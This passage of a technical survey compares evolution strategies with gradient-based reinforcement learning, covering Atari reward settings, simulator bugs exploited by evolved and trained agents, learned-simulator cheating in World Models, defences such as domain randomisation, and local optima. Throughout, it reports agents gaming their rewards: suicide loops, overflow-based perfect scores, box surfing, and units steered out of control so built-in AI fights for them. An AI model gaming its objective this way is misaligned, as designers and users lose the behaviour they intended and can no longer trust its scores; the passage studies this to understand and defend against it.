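| Enduro | 69; 77; 87 | 57 | −82.5; −82.5 | 1,217 to 2,077 | 310 |

A3C, a policy gradient method, did about as badly as ES in Seaquest and worse in Enduro. The agents that did well in both games all used Q-learning. So the low scores in these two games separate Q-learning from the other methods in the table, not gradient-based methods from black-box ones.

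The Q\*bert results are less clear. Without the bug, canonical ES scores roughly the same as the gradient-based agents. The evolved programs, which also come from black-box search, averaged only 770 points, far below the scores the bug produces. The studies used different time limits and starting positions, so only large differences in score are informative.

In Breakout, the best ES policy knocks a hole in one side of the wall and sends the ball through it to score from behind, as the best reinforcement learning agents also do. The ES policy is unreliable, though, and quickly loses from some starting positions.

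### Clipping, lost lives and discounting

Chrabaszcz and colleagues left the game's points unchanged. They let each episode run through all of the player's lives so that the agent could learn strategies spanning several lives. ES then added up the points without discounting.

DQN learned from a different signal. In training it *clipped* rewards, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1. It discounted later rewards with $\gamma = 0.99$, as did A3C. DQN also ended each training episode at the first lost life, as did two of its successors, Rainbow and IQN, but all three played whole games in testing. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out this early ending in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* and object that it gives the agent game-specific help in learning to avoid death.

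A hypothetical example shows how these settings affect a strategy like the suicide loop. Suppose that in each round of the loop the agent loses a life, earns 500 points in a single step and regains the life, and that it can fit 50 rounds into a game. Suppose also that a policy that plays the game as intended colours 120 cubes for 25 points each before losing its first life, and scores nothing afterwards.

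| What the optimiser receives | Suicide loop | Honest play |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points, whole game | 25,000 | 3,000 |
| Raw points, episode ends with the first life | 500 | 3,000 |
| Clipped rewards, whole game | 50 | 120 |
| Clipped rewards, episode ends with the first life | 1 | 120 |

Either change alone makes honest play the better policy. Under the settings in the bottom row, an optimiser would have no reason to learn the loop, however well it explored. Discounting has a weaker effect. If a round of the loop takes 100 steps and each cube takes ten, then with $\gamma = 0.99$, raw points and whole games, the loop is worth about 289 at the start of the game and honest play about 236. The loop is still worth about a fifth more than honest play, compared with more than eight times as much without discounting.

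These settings can also cause unintended solutions. Clipping makes an agent count rewards instead of adding up points. If CoastRunners gave 1,000 points for finishing the race, clipping would make the finish worth no more than a single target, and a boat circling in the lagoon would exceed the finish bonus with its second hit. Without clipping, a rare and valuable reward can dominate the agent's behaviour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues give this as the reason for some of what they saw in other games, where they write that the agent sometimes pursued such rewards to the detriment of the game's main objective. Their best Space Invaders agent hit the mother ship, which occasionally crosses the top of the screen, with 100 percent accuracy. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies appear, to collect points for killing them, but it could not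 tell when the invincibility ran out.

### Gradient-trained agents that die on purpose

If the reward settings explain the suicide loop, gradient-based agents should also learn similar tricks when losing a life carries little penalty. Some have done so. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes the "Score Exploit" in Road Runner, a game in which a coyote chases the player. Deep reinforcement learning agents learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment so that they repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. An agent whose episodes ended at the first death would gain nothing from this.

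*Go-Explore* searches a game by returning to promising places it has already reached and exploring from there. One version uses a policy gradient method to train the network that returns to those places. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms full of hazards, this version learned to sacrifice lives to get past a hazard or to return to a room's entrance more quickly. Losing a life carried no penalty, but a bug in the emulator stopped the agent from reaching the next level on its last life, so sacrificing lives could keep it from advancing. The developers therefore ended the episode at the first death.

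They had to fix another fault in the same game. The score counter rolls over at one million, and the emulator reported this as a reward of −1,000,000. An optimiser that received raw points would have strongly favoured policies that stopped just short of a million. Clipping would have reduced the penalty to −1.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the anecdote collection of Lehman and colleagues, argues more broadly that such behaviour also occurs outside evolutionary methods. It gathers 26 accounts from several branches of machine learning, 16 of them previously undocumented, and states that deep reinforcement learning agents routinely find loopholes in reward functions. Like the earlier anecdotes, these accounts give no failure rate for either family of methods, since nobody records the runs in which an agent played the game as intended.

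Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow without the life signal, with all 18 joystick actions available, and with a 25 percent chance that the game would repeat the previous action. The median score across games, as a share of the human world record, fell from 4.20 to 2.61 percent. The drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8 points that separate Rainbow from DQN when both train under the same procedure. Because they changed all three settings at once, the contribution of the life signal alone is unknown. Still, someone comparing two optimisers under different settings could easily mistake an effect of the settings for a difference between the optimisers.

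The settings are less able to explain why a gradient-based agent would miss the blinking-platform bug than why it would miss the suicide loop. If the bug's points arrive as a long stream of small rewards, clipping leaves most of the incentive to exploit it. If the agent can collect them on its first life, ending the episode at death makes no difference either. In that case, the obstacle may have been finding the bug, which seems to require a particular sequence of hops after the first level.

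Two later Q-learning agents, R2D2 and its descendant Agent57, scored far higher on Q\*bert than the DQN versions in the table. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues introduced R2D2 in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, and Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) introduced Agent57 in *Agent57*. Someone would have to watch the games to tell whether the agents used the bug, since a strong player can also reach a high score by clearing one level after another.

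Agent57's settings would have let it profit from either trick. It did not treat a lost life as the end of the future, and its games could last 30 minutes. It trained 32 related policies with discounts from 0.99 to 0.9999, and chose among them by their undiscounted score over whole episodes. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ the invented suicide loop would be worth about 19,600 of its 25,000 points at the start of the game, against 289 at 0.99. Instead of clipping each reward, Agent57 compressed its estimates of the total still to come, using the function

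$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\right) + 0.001x.$$

This turns 25,000 into about 182 and 3,000 into about 57. It shrinks large totals a great deal but keeps their order, so the loop would still score higher than playing the game as intended. By this point, a gradient-trained agent was learning from a reward close to the one ES had used.

### Ranks and z-scores

ES also transforms its scores, but only after each copy has finished its game. Salimans and colleagues replace the 798 scores with their ranks to limit the influence of outliers and make the search less likely to fall into a local optimum early on. Canonical ES does much the same through its weights $w_i$, which are 8.2 percent for the best copy, 6.8 percent for the runner-up and 0.02 percent for the fiftieth, however far apart their scores are.

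A common alternative is the *z-score*, which subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 999 copies score 1 and one copy scores 100. The mean is 1.099 and the standard deviation about 3.13, so the high scorer has a z-score of about 31.6 and each of the others about −0.03. The update then points almost entirely in the direction of one perturbation. A score of a million in place of 100 would not change this, because the standard deviation would grow along with it. What matters is rarity. If a fraction $p$ of the copies earns one score and the rest earn a single lower one, the high scorers have a z-score of

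$$z = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which is 31.6 for one copy in a thousand, 3 for one in ten and 1 for half of them.

When scores are replaced by ranks, the copy that scored 100 gets the same weight as if it had scored 2, because it ranks first either way. Canonical ES would move the policy by 8.2 percent of that copy's perturbation and fill the other 49 places arbitrarily from the tied copies, whose perturbations add only noise. If the high score was a fluke, this does little harm. If it came from an exploit, the policy moves slightly towards that exploit, and a few more copies may find it in the next round.

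Ranking does not protect against an exploit that many copies can reproduce. Once 50 of the 798 copies (about 6 percent) trigger the bug, they fill all 50 places used for the update. Ranking finished games always places the loop's total of 25,000 above honest play's 3,000, whereas clipping each reward before summing can reverse that order.

Selection by rank can favour a risky policy over one with a better average score. Suppose that half of the copies score 16,000 in every game, while the other half score 17,000 in 8 games out of 30 and 5,000 in the rest. The second group averages only 8,200, but about 106 of its 399 copies will score 17,000 in any given round, and they will take all 50 places. Canonical ES was open to this effect because it played only one game per copy, with a random start. That could help to explain how it settled on a Q\*bert policy that fails in 22 games out of 30, though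 the bug earned so many points that the average score would have favoured the policy too.

Neither weighting is exclusive to one family of methods. GRPO, the policy gradient method for language models, normally converts the scores in each group of answers to z-scores, so a single exploit among 64 answers gets a weight of about 7.9. Qiu and colleagues also use z-scores in their ES for language models, but with only 30 copies per step, a single high-scoring copy gets a weight of about 5.4.

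### Evolved programs that ignore the screen

Wilson and colleagues provide a more extreme example of the behaviour that total scores can reward. Their method, Cartesian genetic programming, evolves short programs instead of adjusting a network. Each program is a graph of at most 40 simple operations, such as adding, comparing or averaging. It takes the red, green and blue pixels of the screen as input, computes one output for each possible action, and plays the action with the highest output. Each round makes nine mutated copies of the current best program and replaces it if one of them scores at least as well. The researchers applied the method to 61 games and tested 10,000 programs in each run.

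In Centipede, an early program used no pixels and had only one active output, which moved the player down and to the left while firing. The player slid into the bottom left corner, which is safe from most enemies, and shot continuously. Wilson and colleagues report that this alone earned a high score. Programs from later in the search used the screen to dodge, but most went back to shooting from the corner once the danger had passed. The final programs averaged 24,708 points, about twice the human tester's 11,963.

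The Kung-Fu Master program barely used the screen. It alternated between a crouching punch and a sideways step, usually choosing the punch based on the average brightness of one colour. It scored up to 57,800, compared with 22,736 for the human tester and 40,835 for the better version of A3C. One of the researchers tried the crouching punch by hand and did better than with normal play.

Both programs score points within the rules of their games. They are unintended solutions only if the designer wanted an agent that can see and respond, which is what a benchmark with pixel input is supposed to test. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work on evolved networks in which controllers given fixed random noise instead of the screen had the best result in 7 of 61 games, compared with 5 for controllers given the pixels. Toromanoff and colleagues explain that this is possible because the emulator is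 deterministic, so an agent can memorise a successful sequence of moves. The usual remedy is to repeat actions at random, which Wilson and colleagues did with a probability of 25 percent. This disrupts a memorised sequence but has no effect on a program that always presses the same buttons.

Wilson and colleagues attribute these simple policies to the way evolution receives its reward. Selection depends only on the score for the whole game, so a simple policy with a good average can displace a complex one before the complex one has matured. They mention novelty search, which rewards unfamiliar behaviour, as a possible remedy. But whole-game reward does not always prevent complex behaviour. In Boxing, the same method with the same kind of reward evolved a program that tracks its opponent and traps it against the ropes. Policy-gradient methods also aim at average return, even though they learn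 from individual steps. Program size is another possible cause, because with at most 40 operations, a program that ignores the screen is much easier to build than one that interprets it. Evolving a large network on whole-game scores, or training a tiny program by gradients, would help to separate the effect of the reward from that of program size.

The Centipede scores also show a weakness in the gradient-based agents. Any of their networks could represent a policy that holds down one combination of buttons, simply by adding a large constant to one output. Yet the DQN and A3C versions in the comparison averaged between 1,997 and 4,881 points, less than half the human tester's score and far below the programs that spend most of the game firing from a corner.

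## Exploits of physics engines and learned simulators

The physics simulators in which researchers train virtual robots are inexact by design, unlike Atari emulators, which run the original game's code, so their bugs are mostly programming mistakes. Physics simulators compute motion in short time steps and use approximate rules for collisions. If a policy earns more reward where these approximations fail, an optimiser will select it over one that would work in the real world. Training can therefore end in an exploit even when the reward specifies exactly what the designer wants, such as speed through water.

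### Energy from nowhere

The simplest way to compute motion is Euler's method. It assumes that an object's speed and acceleration stay constant for a short time step $h$, then updates its position and speed. For a part that swings on a frictionless spring at angular frequency $\omega$, this small error adds energy at every step:

$$E_{\text{new}} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_{\text{old}}.$$

With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a simulated part with $\omega = 1$, which takes about six seconds per swing, gains 1 percent in energy each second, whereas a real part would gain none. With $\omega = 10$, the simulated part gains 1 percent at every step, so its energy grows 2.7-fold each second.

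In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, and some of them exploited errors in his physics simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator first used Euler's method, which worked well for ordinary movement. Creatures selected for swimming then evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Creatures selected for jumping exploited a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. Once these faults were fixed, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

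A simulator can add energy to a bounce if it checks for collisions only once per time step. A 1 kg block falling at 3 metres per second moves 3 cm in 0.01 seconds, so it can be up to 3 cm below the ground before the simulator detects the contact. If the simulator then pushes the block out with a spring force of 10,000 newtons per metre of depth, the spring at 3 cm holds $\tfrac12 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.03^2 = 4.5$ joules, which equals the block's kinetic energy. The block therefore leaves the ground with twice the energy it had on arrival, even if the simulator computes the rest of the bounce perfectly. With a time step of 0.001 seconds, it would gain at most 1 percent.

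Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back up each time, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The optimiser indirectly controlled the accuracy of the simulation, because the robot's body determined the time step. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the step.

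### The landing controller and the wall-climbing robots

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly without too much force. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

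Some of Feldt's controllers got perfect scores for aircraft landings that would have been disastrous. The cause was *overflow*, which happens when a number is too large for the memory set aside for it. For example, a 16-bit counter can reach 65,535, and adding one more returns it to zero. These controllers produced forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero, and so calculated no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

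As the force rises, the score gets worse until the number overflows, and then it becomes perfect. A search that started from gentle braking and took small steps would stop increasing the force long before the overflow. Random starting programs and large mutations can cause an overflow immediately, which may explain why evolution found the fault so early. However, a gradient-based method could also start with an overflow if its untrained network happened to brake violently.

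In the video game *NERO* (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), robots evolve during play, and players put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. Lehman and colleagues write that this happened consistently, which suggests the wiggle was easy to find. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

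Fixing one bug in a simulator can expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They scored each arrangement with the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found a low-energy arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

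### Exploits by gradient-trained agents

These cases all come from evolutionary search, but policy-gradient methods find the same kinds of fault. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. The reward did not directly depend on the boxes and ramps in the environment, which the agents could grab, move and lock in place.

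After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes later the hiders began locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but by 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it was off the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

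Other exploits involved the edges of the simulated world. Dharna and colleagues recount that an early version of the environment had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use it.

Box surfing takes a long series of coordinated actions that random action noise would almost never produce from scratch. The seekers could learn it because they had already learned to use ramps, and each earlier skill had improved their chances of winning. A method that explores through action noise can therefore find exploits that a brief accident would not trigger. The amount of training also mattered, since a run that ended soon after the hiders began locking ramps would not have revealed box surfing.

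Agents can also exploit flaws in the software around a simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe reinforcement learning agents that controlled units in small StarCraft II battles. Their rewards rose as expected, but the agents had learned to run their units out of the area where they controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over the units and fought competently. The researchers changed the boundary rules to stop this.

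### Bodies that flip over

Some well-known exploits in simulators don't involve faulty physics. One example is the Lego-stacking arm that flips its block, from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained the simulated arm to pick up one brick and put it on another. They used a version of DDPG, a gradient-based method that trains one network to estimate the return of each action and another to choose actions with high estimates.

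The arm learned nothing from a reward for successful stacking alone, because it never stacked the bricks by chance. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and for lifting it. The arm collected the lifting reward by flipping the brick, because they had calculated that reward from the wrong point on the brick. The simulator modelled the brick's motion correctly, and a real arm could have flipped it the same way.

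In another failed version of the same attempt to guide the arm with intermediate rewards, the arm stalled, holding on to the brick instead of stacking it. Letting go meant losing the reward for holding before the reward for stacking arrived. With a better set of rewards, the arm learned the whole task and succeeded in 95.5 percent of 1,000 tests.

The half-cheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner in MuJoCo. Its usual reward depends on forward speed and effort but not on posture, and some trained policies flip the body over and run on its back. Falling over doesn't end the episode, so training can keep improving this gait.

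Dharna and colleagues give a closely related example with a humanoid. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the humanoid's torso drops too low. They trained the humanoid with PPGA, a method that combines policy gradients with a search for varied behaviour. They wanted a gait for every possible share of time that each foot could spend on the ground, but assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground the whole time. The humanoid did this by falling over and pushing itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

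An evolutionary method had already produced a similar result with a six-legged robot. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for the fastest gait for every combination of foot-contact times, and in the seemingly impossible case of zero contact, the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. The two results are unusually similar for work on different bodies with different optimisers. This may be due more to a shared goal than to how each method updated its policy, since both deliberately searched for varied behaviour, including gaits that never used the feet.

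### Thousands of simulations at once

Newer simulators run many copies of a robot in parallel. *Towards Reinforcement Learning Based Log Loading Automation* (2025) describes Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's physics simulator, as running thousands of environments at once. This makes rare faults quicker to find. If a fault appears by accident in one episode in a million, a single simulated robot needs about a million episodes to encounter it once, while 4,096 robots in parallel need about 244 rounds. It is an open question whether this speed has led to more exploits in practice, since developers can also use it to test a simulator more thoroughly.

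An agent can encounter a fault without learning to exploit it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) planted a loophole in Ant, a four-legged MuJoCo body normally rewarded for moving forward. The loophole imitated a faulty sensor by giving the agent a bonus of ten times the total contact force whenever that force was above 400 and the forward speed was above 3.5. The bonus was therefore more than 4,000 points in one step, but random movement was unlikely to meet both conditions.

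The researchers trained an agent with TD3, a gradient-based relative of DDPG, and added a bonus to its reward. When scored on the original reward alone, it did worse than an agent trained without the bonus. They suspect that trying to repeat past moments of high contact force is a brittle strategy that doesn't lead to stable movement. If so, an exploit can harm the intended behaviour even when the agent never learns to use it reliably.

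### Cheating inside a learned simulator

Researchers can train a neural network to imitate a game, instead of writing equations of motion, and then train a policy inside the imitation. Ha and Schmidhuber did this in *World Models* (2018) with a task based on the shooter game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The return is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved when the average return is above 750.

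Two networks learned from 10,000 recorded episodes of random play. The first learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. The second, called M, learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the player's action and M's memory of the episode. M also predicted whether the player would die. Together, these predictions were enough to simulate the game.

The policy was a linear controller with 1,088 weights. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). This method learns which directions in weight space to explore most. The only feedback it received was how long each candidate survived. During training, the controller played only in the imitation of the game.

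In early experiments, the controller found a way to move in the learned simulator, M, that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. These movements don't have the same effect in the real game. M was trained on random play, which survives only about 210 steps on average, so its training data included little play that lasted much longer. Its predictions could be badly wrong in such unfamiliar situations, and CMA-ES selected controllers that reached situations where the errors prolonged survival.

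The controller also received M's memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. This made it easier for the controller to find movements that pushed M into a state without fireballs.

To make M harder to exploit, they had designed it to predict a range of possible futures and pick one at random. A setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, controls how random the choice is. At 1, the simulator follows M's predicted probabilities. A lower temperature favours the most likely future, and a higher one makes unlikely futures more common. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 episodes of the real game. The number after ± in this table shows how much scores varied between episodes.

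| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers got nearly perfect scores in the simulator but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Choosing by simulated score alone would have picked the controller that did worst of the five in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated score was less than half as high, but the controller beat the best earlier entry in the real game.

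### Why randomness helped

At low temperatures, the simulator left out the danger altogether. Suppose M gives a 5 percent probability to the branch of the future in which a monster fires. The usual temperature adjustment turns a probability $p$ into

$$p_\tau = \frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.1, the 5 percent probability falls to less than one in a trillion. At 0.5 it is 0.3 percent, and at 1.15 it is about 7 percent. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at 0.1 the monsters failed to shoot, no matter what the controller did. The controller could therefore get a perfect score without cheating, and it had no chance to learn to dodge.

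At higher temperatures, randomness also disrupts tricks that rely on precise control of M. Suppose a trick works only if 20 predictions in a row turn out a particular way. If each does so 99 percent of the time, the trick succeeds in 82 percent of attempts, but at 80 percent it succeeds in only about 1 percent. A controller that watches the fireballs and dodges them can still cope, because it responds to whatever happens.

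Too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn from. At a temperature of 1.30, the score in the real game fell to 753, although it varied much less between episodes. Ha and Schmidhuber treat the temperature as a setting to tune, trading realism against resistance to exploits. Choosing the best value still requires scores from the real game.

Changing the temperature altered both how often monsters fired and how easily the controller could manipulate M, and the table doesn't separate these effects. It also gives only one result per temperature. The gap of 224 points between 1.00 and 1.15 is about three times what chance variation between test episodes would typically produce, but retraining might still reverse the order. The much larger gap between the two lowest temperatures and the rest is harder to attribute to chance.

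The experiment also does not show that ES is especially prone to exploiting simulator errors, because Ha and Schmidhuber trained no gradient-based controller in the same simulator. Such a controller might find the errors even faster, because M is itself a neural network. An optimiser could backpropagate through M to compute which movements would most improve the predicted outcome, which is impossible with an ordinary game.

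### Why anecdotes cannot give rates

These cases show that both families can exploit simulators, but without a record of the runs without exploits, counting cases won't show which family does so more often. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 black-box runs and 2 percent of 1,000 gradient-based runs end in an exploit, giving 100 black-box exploits and 20 gradient-based ones. If researchers write up one in five of the black-box exploits and one in 20 of the gradient-based ones, readers will see 20 black-box cases and one gradient-based case, even though the gradient-based runs were twice as likely to exploit the simulator.

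The way researchers collect anecdotes makes such distortions likely. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers who used policy gradients were unlikely to see the request. Lehman and colleagues also explain that most such surprises are never published, because researchers treat them as obstacles, fix the bug and move on. The fix prevents later runs from repeating the exploit, so the number of bugs left to find depends on who used the simulator first.

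A planted loophole, like the one in Ant, avoids these problems. Because researchers know it exists, they can detect each use automatically and count the runs that never find it. They could give both kinds of optimiser the same loophole and compare how often each finds it, though the result would apply only to loopholes of that kind.

### What the defences assume

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux proposed the *transferability approach* in 2013 for robots evolved in simulation. They occasionally test a few controllers on a real robot and measure how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. A statistical model uses these results to predict the difference for untested controllers. Evolution then selects for both a high simulated score and a small predicted difference. A creature that swam by twitching would be less likely to be selected if the model predicted that it would barely move in real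 water.

This assumes that controllers with similar behaviour transfer similarly, so that a few real tests are informative about many untested ones. The statistical model can be wrong about an exploit unlike anything tested so far, for the same reason that M was wrong about skilful play, although further real tests can correct the error. The approach also requires a robot that can survive the tests, which would rule out trying Feldt's controllers on a real aircraft.

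*Domain randomisation* changes simulator properties such as friction, mass or motor strength between episodes, and the policy has to do well on average. Isaac Gym has this feature built in. The hope is that the real world will fall within the range of variation, and that an exploit which depends on exact values will usually fail. Suppose an exploit scores 1,000 points in 5 percent of the variations and nothing in the rest, while the intended behaviour always scores 100. The exploit averages 50 points, less than the intended behaviour. If it scored 10,000 points when it worked, it would average 500 and outscore the intended behaviour.

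Randomisation also does not remove a fault that every version of the simulator shares. Baker and colleagues varied the number of agents and boxes and the layout of the rooms and walls, but in every layout an agent could "surf", or push itself along while standing on a box. When they reduced the randomisation, fewer stages of strategy appeared, so in this case variety seems to have encouraged the more sophisticated strategies, including surfing.

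*Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) applied the same idea to learned simulators. It randomly switched off parts of the simulator's network, with a different selection at each step, so that a CMA-ES controller could not rely on the quirks of one fixed network. With 64 controllers each playing 16 episodes of 1,000 steps, one round of training could involve about a million versions of the network. Every 25 rounds, the best controller played many further simulated episodes, and the one with the highest average score at the end went on to the real environment. The extra episodes guard against picking a lucky controller, but they can't reveal an error that all the versions share, such as one caused by a situation missing from the training data.

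Both defences target differences between simulation and reality, so neither would have stopped Popov's arm from flipping the brick. Training on real hardware doesn't remove faults in the reward either. Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved physical circuits to produce a steady oscillating signal. One circuit got a nearly perfect score by using tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The scoring rule sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the amplified signal looked steady enough over that time.

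## Why each method stalls in local optima

The boat that keeps ramming a pier is stuck at a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves. Whether a policy is a local optimum depends on which changes the optimiser tries, so a search that adds noise to the weights can stall at different policies from one that adds noise to the actions.

### Rewards that point the wrong way

A reward is *deceptive* if small changes to the policy that raise the reward lead away from the best policy. Suppose a robot earns more reward the closer it finishes to a goal behind a wall. A dead end takes it to within 5 metres of the goal, while the only open route first takes it 40 metres away. A search that accepts only improvements will get stuck in the dead end. This is a stall rather than an exploit, because the robot would still earn the most reward at the goal.

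Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the goal in a reasonable time. By this definition, whether a problem is deceptive depends on the search method as well as the reward, since a method that takes larger steps may escape a local optimum that traps a method taking smaller steps.

They tested the idea in two simulated mazes. A small neural network steered a robot, using six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. They evolved the networks with NEAT, a method that starts with simple networks and gradually adds connections. In one version, selection favoured robots that finished close to the goal. In the other, called *novelty search*, selection ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished somewhere new. The novelty of a finishing position $x$ is its average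 distance from the $k$ nearest positions $\mu_i$ that other robots have reached, including those in an archive of earlier ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

The first robot to enter a dead end therefore gets a high novelty score, but later robots score lower as more of them reach it. A third version selected robots at random.

| Maze | Closeness to goal | Novelty | Random selection |
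|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting for progress toward the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Even in the medium maze, it took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search.

The last row shows a limit of novelty search. With the outer walls gone, a robot could finish somewhere new by wandering in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. The results also depend on how novelty is measured. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots by their distance from the goal instead of their position, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots in different corridors then counted as identical if they were equally far from the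 goal, so the search could miss the corridor that led to the goal.

### How noise in the weights stalls

An evolution strategy maximises a smoothed objective, the average return of its perturbed copies, so the perturbation scale $\sigma$ limits how wide a dip in return it can cross. Suppose one weight, currently −0.03, decides what the boat does. The boat earns 1 point if the weight is below 0, 3 points if it is above 0.1, and nothing in between, where the boat rams the pier.

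With $\sigma = 0.1$, about 10 percent of copies land beyond the pier. Moving the centre to 0 raises the average return from 0.91 to 0.98, so ES moves towards the pier and eventually past it. With $\sigma = 0.02$, a copy must land 6.5 standard deviations away to earn the 3 points, which happens about four times in 100 billion. Moving towards the pier only makes more copies hit it, so ES moves away.

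Increasing $\sigma$ does not reliably help the search escape local optima. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that adding more noise to the weights often does not make behaviour more varied, because heavily perturbed networks may stop working.

ES can also stall when some copies do find something better. Such and colleagues saw this in their image-based version of the hard maze, where a network with over four million weights receives an 84 × 84 pixel image of the maze from above. A genetic algorithm that selected for reward got as far as a dead end near the goal. In 8 of 10 runs, ES stopped earlier, near a narrow corridor on the way there.

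Such and colleagues believe this happened because ES optimises the average score of perturbed copies of a central policy. Suppose the copies average 50 points. If the central policy moved into the corridor, a fifth of the copies would get through and score 80, while the rest would hit the walls and score 40. The average would fall to 48, so ES would not move there. A genetic algorithm would continue from the copies that scored 80. In the experiment, it bred each generation from the best 61 of about 20,000 policies. In the two runs where ES got through the corridor, it ended in the same dead end as the genetic algorithm.

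### How noise in the actions stalls

A policy gradient learns by comparing the actions it samples. As training makes well-rewarded actions more likely, the samples contain fewer alternatives. Researchers track this with the policy's *entropy*,

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln \pi(a),$$

which is zero when the policy always takes the same action and 0.69 when it chooses evenly between two. *Entropy collapse* means that entropy falls to a very low level during training.

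If a policy gives a better action a probability of 0.001, a group of 64 samples has only a 6 percent chance of including it. When all 64 samples take the familiar action and earn the same score, their advantages in GRPO are all zero, so the weights don't change. The policy can therefore stall even when no drop in reward separates it from the better action.

As a policy's entropy falls, improvements that need several unusual actions become especially hard to find. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains language models for long research tasks, reports that a modest drop in entropy at each step can cause a much larger drop in the variety of whole attempts. For example, if a better approach needs ten unusual choices and the probability of each falls from 20 to 10 percent, the chance of sampling all ten falls by a factor of about 1,000.

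*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run for a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. In a choice between two tokens, with entropy measured as above, the less likely token's probability would fall from about 4.7 to 1.3 percent.

According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy collapse comes mainly from tokens with positive advantages, which are those the algorithm rates as better than expected and makes more likely. The updates that improve the policy therefore also narrow its exploration. The paper finds that collapse also depends on how tightly the algorithm clips each update, whether it learns from answers that an older version of the model produced, and how varied the training data is.

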